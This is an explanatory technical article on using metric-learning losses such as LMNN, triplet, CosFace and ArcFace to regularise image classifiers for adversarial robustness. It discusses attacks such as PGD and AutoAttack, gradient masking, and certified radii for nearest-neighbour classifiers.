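# Metric-learning losses as a regulariser for adversarially robust classifiers

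## Adversarial accuracy and the embedding inside a classifier

Metric learning trains a model to place similar inputs close together and dissimilar inputs far apart. When added to an image classifier's usual training loss, a metric-learning term acts as a regulariser, a penalty that favours some solutions over others that fit the training data equally well. Researchers have used it to try to make classifiers resist adversarial examples, which are images altered very slightly and deliberately so that the classifier mislabels them. The reported gains are mostly a few percentage points, and whether gains of that size are real depends a good deal on how hard the evaluators tried to break the classifier.

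### An embedding and a linear layer

A neural network that classifies images has two parts. A deep stack of layers turns the image $x$ into a vector $z$, the embedding (many papers call it the feature or the penultimate representation), and a final linear layer turns $z$ into one score per class. The linear layer holds a weight vector $W_l$ and a constant $b_l$ for each class $l$. The softmax function exponentiates the scores and divides each by their total, which yields a probability for every class:

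$$f(x)_l = \frac{e^{W_l\cdot z+b_l}}{\sum_k e^{W_k\cdot z+b_k}}$$

Cross-entropy, the standard training loss, is $-\log f(x)_y$, where $y$ is the correct label. It decreases as the score of the correct class increases relative to the other scores. It has no term for the distance between the embeddings of two images, and metric learning adds one.

Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Boosting Adversarial Training with Hypersphere Embedding*, drop the constant and write each score as two lengths times a cosine:

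$$W_l\cdot z=\|W_l\|\,\|z\|\cos\theta_l$$

Here $\theta_l$ is the angle between the embedding and the weight vector of class $l$. With two classes, 0 and 1, the classifier chooses class 0 whenever $(W_0-W_1)\cdot z$ is positive. Lengths are positive, so the sign depends only on the angle between $z$ and $W_0-W_1$. A longer embedding makes the classifier more confident but doesn't change its answer. The cross-entropy loss on a correctly classified image still keeps falling as $\|z\|$ grows.

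### How an attacker searches

Adversarial accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier still labels correctly under attack, so it depends on what the attacker may do. Most work on this subject uses CIFAR-10, a dataset of 60,000 colour photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as bird, deer and truck; 10,000 of them are for testing. The attacker may add any perturbation $\delta$ to a test image as long as no colour value changes by more than 8 on the scale from 0 to 255. This limit is written $\|\delta\|_\infty \le 8/255$, where the maximum norm $\|\cdot\|_\infty$ is the largest absolute entry. The attacker knows the network's weights (a "white-box" attack) and succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label (an "untargeted" attack).

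The usual search method is projected gradient descent, or PGD. The attacker begins with a random perturbation inside the budget and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. That gradient shows, for each colour value, whether raising or lowering it makes the classifier do worse. The attacker keeps only the sign, moves every value by a fixed step $\alpha$ in the harmful direction, and pulls back to the edge of the budget any value that has gone past it. Then the cycle repeats:

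$$\delta^{t}=\mathrm{proj}\big(\delta^{t-1}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{\delta}L(f(x+\delta^{t-1}),y))\big)$$

Discarding the gradient's magnitude suits this budget because the limit applies to each colour value separately. Changing one value doesn't reduce how much the others can change, so to a first approximation the best move is to change every value by the full amount allowed. A common step size is 2/255. PGD-20 takes twenty steps, and the one-step version is called the fast gradient sign method (FGSM).

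Adversarial attacks can reduce an ordinary network's accuracy to zero. In *Metric Learning for Adversarial Robustness* (Mao, Zhong and colleagues, 2019), a CIFAR-10 classifier trained without any defence had 95.01% accuracy on clean images, 13.35% under the FGSM attack and 0% under seven steps of the PGD attack.

### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training is the most widely used defence, and nearly every serious metric-learning method builds on it or competes with it. The idea is to minimise the loss on the worst perturbation rather than on the clean image:

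$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\;\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le 8/255}L(f_\theta(x+\delta),y)$$

Nobody can solve the inner maximum exactly, so adversarial training runs PGD against the current weights for each batch of images, then updates the weights on the attacked images. With the usual ten attack steps, a training iteration takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one, according to Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*.

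Two variants recur as baselines. TRADES applies cross-entropy to the clean image and adds a penalty on the difference between the network's predictions for the clean and attacked versions. The penalty's weight sets the balance between clean and adversarial accuracy. Adversarial logit pairing trains on both versions and penalises the distance between their logits (vectors of class scores). This already pulls an image and its attacked copy together, but the loss has no term that pushes other classes away. Mao and colleagues object that the method distorts the loss function and copes poorly with untargeted attacks.

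In *DIGN*, Ye, Wang and Zhou (2026) trained WRN-28-4, a small wide residual network with 28 layers, on the standard CIFAR-10 training images. Adversarial training gave 83.37% accuracy on clean images and 52.90% under the PGD-20 attack. TRADES gave 82.19% and 50.26%.

### Why one attack is not enough

An attack can miss adversarial examples, so accuracy under any particular attack is an upper bound on the accuracy that would remain if the attacker found every adversarial example within the budget. The looseness of this bound varies between networks. *AutoAttack*, the stronger test described below, lowers the accuracy of the adversarially trained network of Ye and colleagues from 52.90% under PGD to 48.96%. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), a larger network trained with a one-step method that needs little compute scores 51.31% under PGD with fifty steps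 but only 42.43% under AutoAttack. The two networks are less than two points apart under PGD and more than six points apart under AutoAttack.

The bound becomes badly misleading when a defence masks gradients, that is, when it misleads the attacker's gradient steps while the adversarial examples stay where they were. It need not be deliberate. One route runs through the confidence effect described above. Pang and colleagues derive the gradient that PGD follows:

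$$\nabla_{x'}L=-\sum_{l\neq y} f(x')_l\,\nabla_{x'}\big((W_y-W_l)\cdot z'\big)$$

where $x'$ is the attacked image and $z'$ its embedding. The probability of a wrong class multiplies each term. If the network has inflated its scores enough, those probabilities round to zero in the computer's arithmetic, the gradient goes with them, and PGD has no direction to follow. Yet multiplying every score by a constant changes no prediction, so the network is exactly as easy to fool as before.

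Hard switches inside a network cause similar trouble. Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, describes a defence whose output depends on which class an earlier stage ranks highest. The gradient available to the attacker poorly matches what the network computes, and a tiny change to the image can flip the ranking and make the last gradient useless for the next step. Wang therefore attacks smoother substitutes for the network and applies the resulting images to the real one.

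Randomness is the third common cause, and it makes the system proposed by Ye and colleagues hard to interpret. They freeze a TRADES network, insert small trainable modules, add random noise to every input and smooth the noisy image with a filter. The full system reaches 76.11% under a version of AutoAttack adapted to random models. But gradients computed under two different draws of the noise are almost perpendicular, so an attacker must average over many draws to get a useful gradient. Without the filter, accuracy under PGD-20 falls from 74.90% to 68.67% as the attacker goes from 5 draws per step to 30. With the noise also switched off, accuracy is 37.38%, below the original TRADES network's 46.99%. The complete system loses less than a point when the attacker uses more draws, and it also holds up against an attack that uses no gradients, so its accuracy cannot be dismissed as masking. Still,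 the modules did not make the underlying network more robust, and 76.11% is not comparable with a figure for a deterministic classifier.

### AutoAttack

Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published AutoAttack in 2020 to take these choices out of the hands of the people defending a model. It runs four attacks, and an image counts as correctly classified only if it survives all of them. Wang lists the parts:

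- APGD-CE, a modified PGD on the cross-entropy loss.
- APGD-DLR, the same search on a ratio of differences between class scores. Multiplying all the scores by a constant leaves such a ratio unchanged, so inflated scores offer no protection against it.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label.
- Square, a random search that queries the network's outputs and uses no gradients at all.

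The ensemble has no step size or other parameters for the user to tune. This matters because a researcher who tests their own defence with a badly tuned PGD attack will unintentionally overestimate its adversarial accuracy. Croce and Hein ran the ensemble on more than fifty models and in nearly every case found lower accuracy than the original publication had reported. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes the ensemble as the standard tool of RobustBench, the public leaderboard for adversarial accuracy.

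The mixture also gives a rough test for masking. If Square breaks images that the gradient attacks could not, something is wrong with the gradients. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports that FAB and Square broke no images on its networks beyond those the two APGD searches had already broken, and cautiously interprets this as consistent with unmasked gradients.

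Accuracy under AutoAttack is also an upper bound on robust accuracy. Because the attack is fixed, a defence can defeat it without being robust, so RobustBench restricts which models may enter. It bars randomised models and models that run an optimisation loop at prediction time, because such defences often only make gradient attacks harder. It also invites adaptive attacks, which are designed against a particular defence, and records the lowest accuracy anyone has found.

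### What a point is worth

Bunzel (2026) reviewed the 98 robust CIFAR-10 models on the leaderboard for the 8/255 budget in *VanillaBench*. Their mean AutoAttack accuracy is 53.44%. The best model reaches 75.28% under AutoAttack and 93.6% on clean images.

Most of that record came from scale. Before 2024 the best result was 70.69%, which a change of architecture raised to 71.07%. Bartoldson and colleagues then reached 73.71% by training a much larger network on 500 million samples, drawing on 300 million distinct synthetic images from generative models. Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024) raised this to 75.28% without further training in *MeanSparse*. Before each activation function, they replaced every value close to its channel's average with the average itself, which removes small variations that an attacker could exploit. They acknowledge that this masks gradients, and they tried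 an attack designed around the operation only on a ResNet-18, a far smaller network. The benefit there was slightly smaller, with 53.56% accuracy against 51.56% without MeanSparse. The record is therefore probably real in part, but 73.71% is the safer reference point, and *Lipschitz Thinking*, a survey from October 2026, still gives 74% as the state of the art.

Wang replaced the final linear layer of the 2024 network with one that measures distances to class averages, and reports adversarial accuracy of 76.4%, up from 74.1%. The 76.4% figure comes from Wang's own attack protocol and is not a leaderboard entry.

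Adversarial accuracy probably has a ceiling below 100%. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted curves to their training runs and predict a plateau near 90%. Reaching it would take roughly $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, about a billion times as many as their own record-setting model used. Three members of the team also looked at the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled their best network. They misclassified enough of them to put average human accuracy on the whole test set at about 90% too, because some of the perturbed images no longer match their labels.

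Metric-learning papers rarely work at this scale. Their networks mostly score around 50%, where a gain of one or two points is easy to get. Ye and colleagues repeated the same adversarial training with three random seeds and found a standard deviation under AutoAttack of 0.38 points for their smaller network and 1.14 for a wider one. Amini and colleagues gained 1.25 points on a ResNet-18 under the two APGD searches with their averaging trick alone. Even for plain adversarial training and TRADES, accuracy is three or four points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD-20, so a two-point advantage under PGD-20 is weak evidence of greater robustness unless it also appears under AutoAttack.

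### Where the embedding goes under attack

The case for a metric-learning term starts from an observation by Mao and colleagues. When they plotted embeddings, they saw that an attack moves an image's embedding away from its own class and towards the wrong one, and that adversarial training only partly prevents this. Because the last layer is linear, any successful attack must move the embedding across the boundary between two classes. But in an undefended network, the embeddings of attacked images move further, into the middle of the wrong class, where nothing distinguishes them from those of its genuine members.

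Training each class into a tight group with a wide gap around it can keep a small change in pixels from moving an image into another class. Widening the gap by scaling up all the embeddings does not help, because doubling every distance between embeddings also doubles how far a given perturbation moves them.

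## The large-margin nearest-neighbour loss and its form on a sphere

If scaling up the embeddings achieves nothing, the gap between classes must be wide relative to the spread within each class to be useful. In *Distance Metric Learning for Large Margin Nearest Neighbor Classification*, Weinberger and Saul (2009) built this comparison into a training loss called large-margin nearest neighbour (LMNN).

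The large-margin nearest-neighbour loss was designed for the k-nearest-neighbour rule, a much simpler classifier than a neural network. The rule stores the training set and gives a new example the majority label among the $k$ stored examples closest to it. Apart from $k$, the only thing to choose is the distance. The default, Euclidean distance between raw inputs, ignores the task, but classifying photographs of faces by age should require a different distance from classifying them by gender.

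### Target neighbours and impostors

LMNN learns a matrix $A$ and measures the squared distance between two inputs after multiplying both by it:

$$D(x_a,x_b)=\|A(x_a-x_b)\|^2=(x_a-x_b)^\top M\,(x_a-x_b),\qquad M=A^\top A$$

This is a (squared) Mahalanobis distance. The matrix $M$ can stretch directions that separate the classes and shrink directions that don't. If $M$ is the identity, the distance is Euclidean. Ghojogh, Ghodsi and colleagues (2022) prove in *Spectral, Probabilistic, and Deep Metric Learning* that every such distance is a Euclidean distance after a linear projection, so learning one is the same as learning a linear embedding, $z=Ax$.

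The LMNN loss has one term that pulls similar points together and another that pushes dissimilar points apart. The second term is needed because, as Ghojogh and colleagues note, minimising only the distances between similar points has the trivial solution $M=0$, which maps all the data to a single point.

Before training, the user picks for each input $x_a$ a set $T(a)$ of $k$ target neighbours, examples of the same class that ought to end up closest to it. Weinberger and Saul took the nearest same-class examples by Euclidean distance, three for each input, and kept the list fixed. The pull term adds up the distances to them:

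$$\varepsilon_{\text{pull}}(A)=\sum_a\sum_{p\in T(a)}\|A(x_a-x_p)\|^2$$

An impostor is an example $x_n$ of another class that is closer to $x_a$ than one of its target neighbours $x_p$, or farther away by no more than one unit of squared distance:

$$\|A(x_a-x_n)\|^2\le\|A(x_a-x_p)\|^2+1$$

The push term adds up the amounts by which impostors violate this margin:

$$\varepsilon_{\text{push}}(A)=\sum_a\sum_{p\in T(a)}\;\sum_{n:\,y_n\neq y_a}\big[1+\|A(x_a-x_p)\|^2-\|A(x_a-x_n)\|^2\big]_+$$

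The bracket $[u]_+$ equals $u$ when $u$ is positive and zero otherwise. This is the hinge loss, which support vector machines (SVMs) also use. An example of another class that is already far enough away adds nothing to the loss. The total loss is $(1-\mu)\,\varepsilon_{\text{pull}}+\mu\,\varepsilon_{\text{push}}$. Weinberger and Saul set $\mu=0.5$ and found that the results hardly depended on this value.

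The value 1 in the push term only sets the unit of length, because with a margin of $c$ instead, the best matrix would be the same one multiplied by $\sqrt{c}$. The margin has an effect only because of the pull term. Without that term, as soon as every target neighbour is closer than every example of another class, multiplying $A$ by a large enough number would bring the push term to zero without changing which examples are neighbours. The pull term penalises this scaling, which increases the distances between target neighbours.

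The total loss is convex in $M$, so any local minimum a solver finds is also a global minimum. Very few of the triplets matter. In an earlier conference paper of the same title, Weinberger, Blitzer and Saul counted 3.3 billion constraints on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images. Only 243,596 of them were active, fewer than one in 13,000. Their solver took advantage of this by monitoring a fraction of the constraints at a time, and finished in four hours.

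### Why it suits nearest neighbours

The push term is an upper bound on the number of leave-one-out errors the rule makes on the training set. If the rule mislabels $x_a$ using all the other training examples, then at least one example of another class is closer to $x_a$ than one of its target neighbours, and that triplet adds at least 1 to the push term. Unlike the error count, the push term changes smoothly enough for gradient methods.

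LMNN also doesn't require all the examples of a class to be close together, because a nearest-neighbour classifier works well on a class made of several separate clumps, provided each example has a few neighbours of its own class. Weinberger and Saul illustrated this with 2,000 points from two classes in alternating stripes, split into two groups far apart. LMNN lowered the nearest-neighbour test error from 6.9% to 3.7%, while linear discriminant analysis, an older method that shrinks the spread of each class as a whole, raised it to 49.0%.

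The gains on real data were substantial but uneven. Test error fell from 2.43% to 1.72% on MNIST and from 8.60% to 4.36% on recordings of spoken letters. On newsgroup articles it fell from 18.22% to 14.98%, but an SVM that used the full vocabulary had an error of only 8.04%.

Weinberger and Saul justify the margin as protection against small amounts of noise in the training inputs. Robustness to such noise is weaker than adversarial robustness, because an attacker changes an input in the worst direction instead of a random one. They measured accuracy only on ordinary test data.

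The linear map is the main limitation. When one class forms a ring around another, no single matrix can help. In the paper's example of this, every training point had a nearest neighbour of the wrong class. Learning three matrices for different regions fixed the problem, and a deep network is a more general solution.

### FaceNet and the unit sphere

Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin (2015), in *FaceNet*, kept the hinge and replaced $Ax$ by a deep convolutional network with 128 outputs. They divide each output vector $z$ by its length, which puts the embedding $\hat z=z/\|z\|$ on the unit sphere. Each training triplet consists of an anchor $a$, a positive $p$ showing the same person and a negative $n$ showing someone else:

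$$\ell_{\text{triplet}}=\big[\|\hat z_a-\hat z_p\|^2-\|\hat z_a-\hat z_n\|^2+\alpha\big]_+$$

FaceNet credits LMNN for the idea but makes two changes besides the network. It has no list of target neighbours, so any two photographs of the same person can serve as anchor and positive. It also drops the separate pull term, which isn't needed to prevent inflation because every embedding has a fixed length.

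Squared distance on the sphere depends only on the angle $\theta$ between two embeddings. Expanding the square gives

$$\|\hat z_a-\hat z_b\|^2=\|\hat z_a\|^2+\|\hat z_b\|^2-2\,\hat z_a\cdot\hat z_b=2-2\cos\theta$$

since both lengths are 1 and the dot product of unit vectors is the cosine of the angle between them. Identical embeddings are at squared distance 0, perpendicular ones at 2 and opposite ones at 4. Substituting this into the triplet loss turns it into a statement about cosines:

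$$\ell_{\text{triplet}}=\big[\alpha-2(\cos\theta_{ap}-\cos\theta_{an})\big]_+$$

A margin of $\alpha$ in squared distance is thus a margin of $\alpha/2$ in cosine. Schroff and colleagues used $\alpha=0.2$, so the loss is zero once the positive's cosine exceeds the negative's by 0.1. Unlike the margin of 1 in LMNN, this margin has an absolute meaning, because the embeddings have fixed length and cannot be rescaled. Normalising does not make the network less sensitive, however, because a small change in the pixels can still rotate a unit vector by a large angle.

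They trained the network on 100 to 200 million photographs of about 8 million people, for 1,000 to 2,000 hours on a cluster of processors. On Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), the usual test set for this task, it judged whether two photographs showed the same person with 99.63% accuracy, a record at the time.

### Hard and semi-hard negatives

The number of triplets grows with the cube of the number of images, and the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 form about 11 trillion. After a little training, most triplets satisfy the margin, so their loss and gradient are zero. Negative mining searches for the triplets that still contribute to the gradient.

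An anchor's hardest positive is the farthest image of the same class, and its hardest negative is the closest image of another class. Searching the whole training set for them would take too long and would turn up mostly mislabelled and badly photographed faces, so Schroff and colleagues searched within each batch. A batch held around 1,800 images, with about 40 of each sampled person so that every anchor had positives. They used all the anchor–positive pairs and mined only the negatives, which in their experience made training more stable.

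Even within a batch, always taking the hardest negative can make the network collapse early in training, mapping every image to one point. This may happen because collapse can lower the hinge loss. At the start, the hardest negative is often closer to the anchor than the positive is, so the triplet's loss is greater than $\alpha$. If all embeddings coincide, both distances are zero and the loss is exactly $\alpha$.

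Schroff and colleagues avoided this with semi-hard negatives, which are farther from the anchor than the positive but still inside the margin:

$$\|\hat z_a-\hat z_p\|^2<\|\hat z_a-\hat z_n\|^2<\|\hat z_a-\hat z_p\|^2+\alpha$$

Such a triplet always has a loss between 0 and $\alpha$, so collapsing the embedding would increase it. However, the loss ignores negatives that are already closer to the anchor than the positive is, which are the cases an attacker produces.

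### One weight vector per class

Another line of face-recognition research never compares two images during training. It keeps the classifier's final linear layer and modifies the softmax. *NormFace*, from 2017, is the simplest version. It removes the constants $b_l$ and scales both the embedding and each class's weight vector to unit length. Every score is then a cosine, which the loss multiplies by a scale $s$:

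$$\ell_{\text{NormFace}}=-\log\frac{e^{s\cos\theta_y}}{\sum_l e^{s\cos\theta_l}}$$

The predicted class is the one whose weight vector makes the smallest angle $\theta_l$ with the embedding, as *Inspecting class hierarchies in classification-based metric learning models* (2023) explains.

The scale $s$ is necessary. When the weight vectors of ten classes are spread as evenly as possible, the cosine between any two is $-1/9$. The best possible embedding coincides with its own class's weight vector, but with $s=1$ the softmax still gives the true class a probability of only $e/(e+9e^{-1/9})$, about 25%. Training would therefore keep adjusting the network even when its embeddings could not be improved. According to the survey *Deep Face Recognition* (2018), *NormFace* proved that the loss stays at a high value without a scale.

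Wang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *CosFace*, turned this reasoning into a lower bound. For $C$ classes and a desired probability $P$ at the class centre,

$$s\ge\frac{C-1}{C}\log\frac{(C-1)P}{1-P}$$

For ten classes and $P=0.99$, the bound is about 6.1. For the 10,575 people in their smaller training set, it is about 13.9, and they used $s=64$. At that scale, a difference of 0.5 between two cosines becomes odds of $e^{32}$ to 1. A fixed scale can therefore bring back the saturated probabilities that mask gradients, even though the network can no longer inflate its embeddings.

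Normalisation alone does not create a gap between classes, because an embedding can be on the correct side of the boundary but very close to it. Three losses add a margin by lowering the true class's score during training, but not at test time.

Liu, Wen and colleagues (2017), in *SphereFace*, multiply the true angle by an integer $m$:

$$\ell_{\text{SphereFace}}=-\log\frac{e^{\|z\|\cos(m\theta_y)}}{e^{\|z\|\cos(m\theta_y)}+\sum_{l\neq y}e^{\|z\|\cos\theta_l}}$$

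They normalise the weights but not the embeddings, so the length $\|z\|$ takes the place of $s$. Because $\cos(m\theta)$ starts rising again once $m\theta$ passes 180 degrees, they replace it beyond that point with a function that keeps falling. They found that $m$ must be at least $2+\sqrt3\approx3.73$ for two classes, and at least 3 for several evenly spaced ones, to keep the widest angle within a class below the narrowest angle between classes. They chose $m=4$, which raised accuracy on LFW to 99.42%, from 97.90% with $m=1$ (no margin).

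Wang and colleagues object that this margin shrinks with the angle between two weight vectors. Classes that look alike, which need the margin most, get the least of it. CosFace therefore subtracts a constant from the cosine and normalises the embeddings as well:

$$\ell_{\text{CosFace}}=-\log\frac{e^{s(\cos\theta_y-m)}}{e^{s(\cos\theta_y-m)}+\sum_{l\neq y}e^{s\cos\theta_l}}$$

Accuracy improved as $m$ increased from 0 and levelled off at 0.35. Training failed to converge when $m$ was above 0.45. The upper limit on $m$ depends on how far apart the classes can be placed. For $C$ classes, the limit is in theory $C/(C-1)$ if the embedding has enough dimensions, but for eight classes on a circle it is only $1-\cos 45°$, about 0.29.

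ArcFace (2019) adds the margin to the angle, so the true class's score becomes $s\cos(\theta_y+m)$ and the other scores do not change. *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (2020) classifies this as an additive-angular margin.

The last column gives an example in which the nearest wrong class is 80 degrees from the embedding. It shows how close the embedding must be to its own class's weight vector for the true class to keep the highest score in training.

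| Loss | Score of the true class | Example margin | Largest permitted $\theta_y$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| NormFace | $s\cos\theta_y$ | none | 80° |
| SphereFace | $\lVert z\rVert\cos(m\theta_y)$ | $m=4$ | 20° |
| CosFace | $s(\cos\theta_y-m)$ | $m=0.35$ | 58° |
| ArcFace | $s\cos(\theta_y+m)$ | $m=0.5$ radians | 51° |

*AdaCos* (2019) plots the probability of the true class against its angle and finds that the scale $s$ stretches or squeezes the curve, while the margin $m$ only shifts it. Its proposed loss drops the margin and adjusts the scale automatically. The exact form of the margin probably matters less than the original papers suggest. *Unifying Margin Based Softmax Losses in Face Recognition* (2023) reports that all the formulations perform similarly once training has converged, and that some margin settings make the embeddings collapse.

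### Comparing images or comparing with class weights

Metric-learning and classification losses are more alike than they seem. *Classification is a Strong Baseline for Deep Metric Learning* (2018) treats a class's weight vector as a proxy, meaning a learned stand-in for the images of that class. On this view, a softmax loss compares an image with the proxies, whereas a triplet loss compares it with other images.

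Proxies need little computation when there are few classes. On CIFAR-10 each image needs ten cosines, which an ordinary classifier computes anyway, and every image in the batch contributes to the loss without any mining. Liu and colleagues make this their main practical argument against triplets, whose performance depends on a slow and delicate procedure for selecting them. When there are very many classes, proxies become more demanding than triplets. For FaceNet's 8 million people, a final layer with one 128-dimensional vector per person would contain about a billion weights.

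A triplet loss also requires less label information than a class-weight loss. It requires only two images known to match and a third known not to match them, rather than the class of each image, so an image and its attacked copy can also serve as the matching pair. The triplet loss acts directly on distances between images and, as Schroff and colleagues point out, allows the photographs of one person to spread along a surface instead of gathering at a point.

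In face recognition, the class-weight losses SphereFace and CosFace outperformed the triplet loss when all were trained with the same 64-layer network and about half a million images. Wang and colleagues tested how often each loss picked out the right person among a million distractor photographs, and report 54.85% for plain softmax, 64.79% for the triplet loss, 72.72% for SphereFace and 77.11% for CosFace. SphereFace with normalised embeddings reached 75.42%, so more than half of CosFace's advantage over the original SphereFace came from normalisation rather than the new margin. The triplet loss may do better with far more training data, which FaceNet had.

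This ranking may not carry over to adversarial robustness. A face recogniser is used on people who were not in its training set, so its users discard the final layer and compare embeddings, whereas a CIFAR-10 classifier has the same ten classes in training and testing and keeps its final layer. Wang and colleagues say that their margin makes a small perturbation near the boundary less likely to cause an error, but they mean a perturbation of the embedding, and all their tests use unattacked photographs.

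### Adding the hinge to cross-entropy

To regularise a classifier with the triplet loss, one adds the hinge to cross-entropy with a weight $\lambda$:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log f(x_a)_{y_a}+\lambda\,\big[\|\hat z_a-\hat z_p\|^2-\|\hat z_a-\hat z_n\|^2+\alpha\big]_+$$

During training, we average this over the anchors in a batch. Setting $\lambda=0$ gives the ordinary classifier, and a very large $\lambda$ gives an embedding that the linear layer may not classify well. The classifier still predicts through the softmax, so the triplets affect only training.

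Such combinations have several precedents in face recognition. *The Elements of End-to-end Deep Face Recognition* (Du, Shi and colleagues, 2020) puts them in a separate category of hybrid methods. *A Survey of Face Recognition* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2022) describes one that is a weighted sum of a softmax loss, a term that shortens the distance within matching pairs, and a modified triplet term. *Scalable Angular Discriminative Deep Metric Learning for Face Recognition* (2018) adds a hinge of the form $\lambda[\alpha-\cos\theta_y]_+$ to a normalised softmax, which penalises an image whose cosine with its own class's weight vector is below the threshold $\alpha$. The hinge contains no negatives, so only the softmax pushes images away from other classes.

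Liu and colleagues argued against combining softmax with a margin on Euclidean distance, because embeddings trained with softmax spread out by angle and such a margin fits them poorly. Normalising the embeddings inside the hinge largely solves this problem, since squared distance on the sphere is a function of the angle. A mismatch remains if the linear layer receives the unnormalised $z$, because training can then lower the cross-entropy by lengthening $z$, which does not affect the hinge.

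The formula leaves most of the design of adversarial training open, and the most consequential choice is which images to attack. On clean training images, a well-trained network satisfies nearly all the triplets, and the hinge is zero for those. Attacking the anchor, the positive or the negative creates violations again, but each choice produces a different set. The training attack can also aim to raise the cross-entropy, the hinge or their sum, and this choice determines where the embeddings move.

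Two methods called "triplet loss" may have little in common beyond the hinge, because they can differ in the layer, the distance and the negatives they use. The hinge can act on the last embedding or on an earlier layer. A gap at the last embedding is nearer to the decision, while a gap at an earlier layer can be undone by the layers after it. The distance can be squared Euclidean distance, the cosine or the angle itself, and these weight large and small separations differently. Squared distance, for example, changes very little per degree near zero and changes fastest at 90 degrees. The negatives can be random, hardest or semi-hard examples, drawn from clean or attacked images.

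### An example on the unit circle

Put the embeddings on a circle, with the anchor at 0 degrees, the positive at −30 and the negative at 50, and use a margin of 0.5 on squared distance. The distances are

$$\|\hat z_a-\hat z_p\|^2=2-2\cos30°\approx0.268,\qquad\|\hat z_a-\hat z_n\|^2=2-2\cos50°\approx0.714$$

and the loss is $0.268-0.714+0.5\approx0.05$. The positive is closer, so a nearest-neighbour rule would label the anchor correctly. The negative is just inside the margin, which makes it semi-hard.

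Now suppose an attack on the anchor image turns its embedding to 15 degrees, while the other two stay put. The angle to the positive grows to 45 degrees and the angle to the negative shrinks to 35:

$$\ell=(2-2\cos45°)-(2-2\cos35°)+0.5\approx0.586-0.362+0.5\approx0.72$$

The loss has grown more than thirteenfold, and the negative is now closer to the anchor than the positive is, so semi-hard mining would skip this triplet. With the other two embeddings held fixed, the gradient of the squared-distance difference with respect to the anchor is $2(\hat z_n-\hat z_p)$, so a training step moves the attacked embedding away from the negative and towards the positive.

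In this example, meeting the margin adds little protection. The point halfway between the positive and the negative is at 10 degrees, so an attacker must turn the original anchor by more than 10 degrees to make the negative nearer. The loss reaches zero when the anchor is at about −1.2 degrees, which raises the necessary turn to about 11.2 degrees. The pixel change needed to turn an embedding that far depends on the network, and the hinge loss on clean images does not constrain it.

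## When distance between embeddings guarantees robustness

A hinge loss on embeddings widens the feature margin, which is the gap between an image's distance to the nearest wrong class and its distance to its own class. An attacker has to overcome the input margin, the smallest change in the pixels that alters the prediction. The feature margin can grow while the input margin shrinks, as LMNN shows. *Provably Robust Metric Learning* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2020) computes exact input margins for a classifier that copies the label of the single nearest neighbour. On MNIST, plain Euclidean distance between images gave an error of 3.3% without an attack, 11.2% when the attacker could add any perturbation of Euclidean length 0.5, and 27.4% at length 1. With a distance learned by LMNN, the corresponding errors were 3.2%, 64.1% and 99.9%. LMNN was less robust than Euclidean distance on five of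 the six datasets, and on the sixth, Euclidean distance had a 32% error even without an attack.

Lowering the LMNN loss can shrink the input margin. For example, the anchor is at $(0,0)$, an example of the same class is at $(-0.5,0)$ and an example of another class is at $(2,0.1)$. Under Euclidean distance, the LMNN push term is zero, the pull term is 0.25, and an attacker must move the anchor by 0.75 to bring it closer to the wrong class. If the matrix $A$ instead discards the first coordinate and multiplies the second by 20, the anchor and its neighbour coincide, the example of the other class is at distance 2, and the LMNN loss falls to zero. But a change of just over 0.05 in the second coordinate is now enough to fool the classifier, so the input margin is a fifteenth of what it was.

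### The nearest-neighbour condition

What the hinge lacks is a limit on how far a change in the input can move the embedding. A map has Lipschitz constant $L$ if, for every input $x$ and perturbation $\delta$,

$$\|z(x+\delta)-z(x)\|\le L\,\|\delta\|$$

In the example, $L$ rose from 1 to 20. Suppose a classifier stores some embeddings and gives a new image the label of the nearest one. Let $d_+$ be the distance from the image's embedding to the nearest stored embedding of the right class, and $d_-$ the distance to the nearest one of any wrong class. The attack moves the image's embedding by at most $L\|\delta\|$. By the triangle inequality, its distance to any stored point changes by at most the same amount. In the worst case $d_+$ grows to $d_++L\|\delta\|$ while $d_-$ shrinks to $d_--L\|\delta\|$. The right class is still nearer as long as

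$$2L\,\|\delta\|<d_--d_+,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad\|\delta\|<r=\frac{d_--d_+}{2L}$$

Here $r$ is a certified radius, meaning that no attack within it can succeed. Adversarial accuracy is therefore at least the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly with a radius above the budget. Accuracy under PGD or AutoAttack, by contrast, is an upper bound. The argument holds for any norm on the input, provided that $L$ refers to the same norm.

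Half the gap is a slightly cautious estimate. With one stored embedding $z_+$ for the right class and one, $z_-$, for the wrong class, the boundary is the plane halfway between them, and the exact distance to it is

$$\gamma=\frac{d_-^2-d_+^2}{2\,\|z_--z_+\|}$$

which is never less than $(d_--d_+)/2$. In the earlier example on the unit circle, with the positive 30 degrees away and the negative 50, half the gap is 0.164 and the exact distance is 0.174.

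Touza (2026), in *Evolutionary Adaptive Metric Learning*, proves the condition for a distance whose matrix varies from point to point. The constant that replaces $L$ depends on how much the matrix stretches the input and how quickly the matrix changes. If the classifier takes a vote among the $k$ nearest neighbours, the relevant gap is between the distances to the $k$-th and $(k+1)$-th neighbours, because an attack too small to close it cannot change which neighbours vote.

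Touza's method rewards the gap during training but does little to limit $L$. It searches for the matrices with a genetic algorithm whose objective includes a hinge on the relative gap, $(d_--d_+)/(d_-+d_+)$. Across thirteen datasets, strong random noise on the test inputs lowered the method's accuracy by 5.8 points, compared with 3.8 for plain Euclidean distance. Part of the reason is that the method usually selected a single neighbour, the choice most sensitive to noise.

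### The limit on the unit sphere

Normalised embeddings turn the condition into a definite ceiling. Two unit vectors are at most 2 apart, so $d_--d_+\le 2$ and

$$r\le\frac{1}{L}$$

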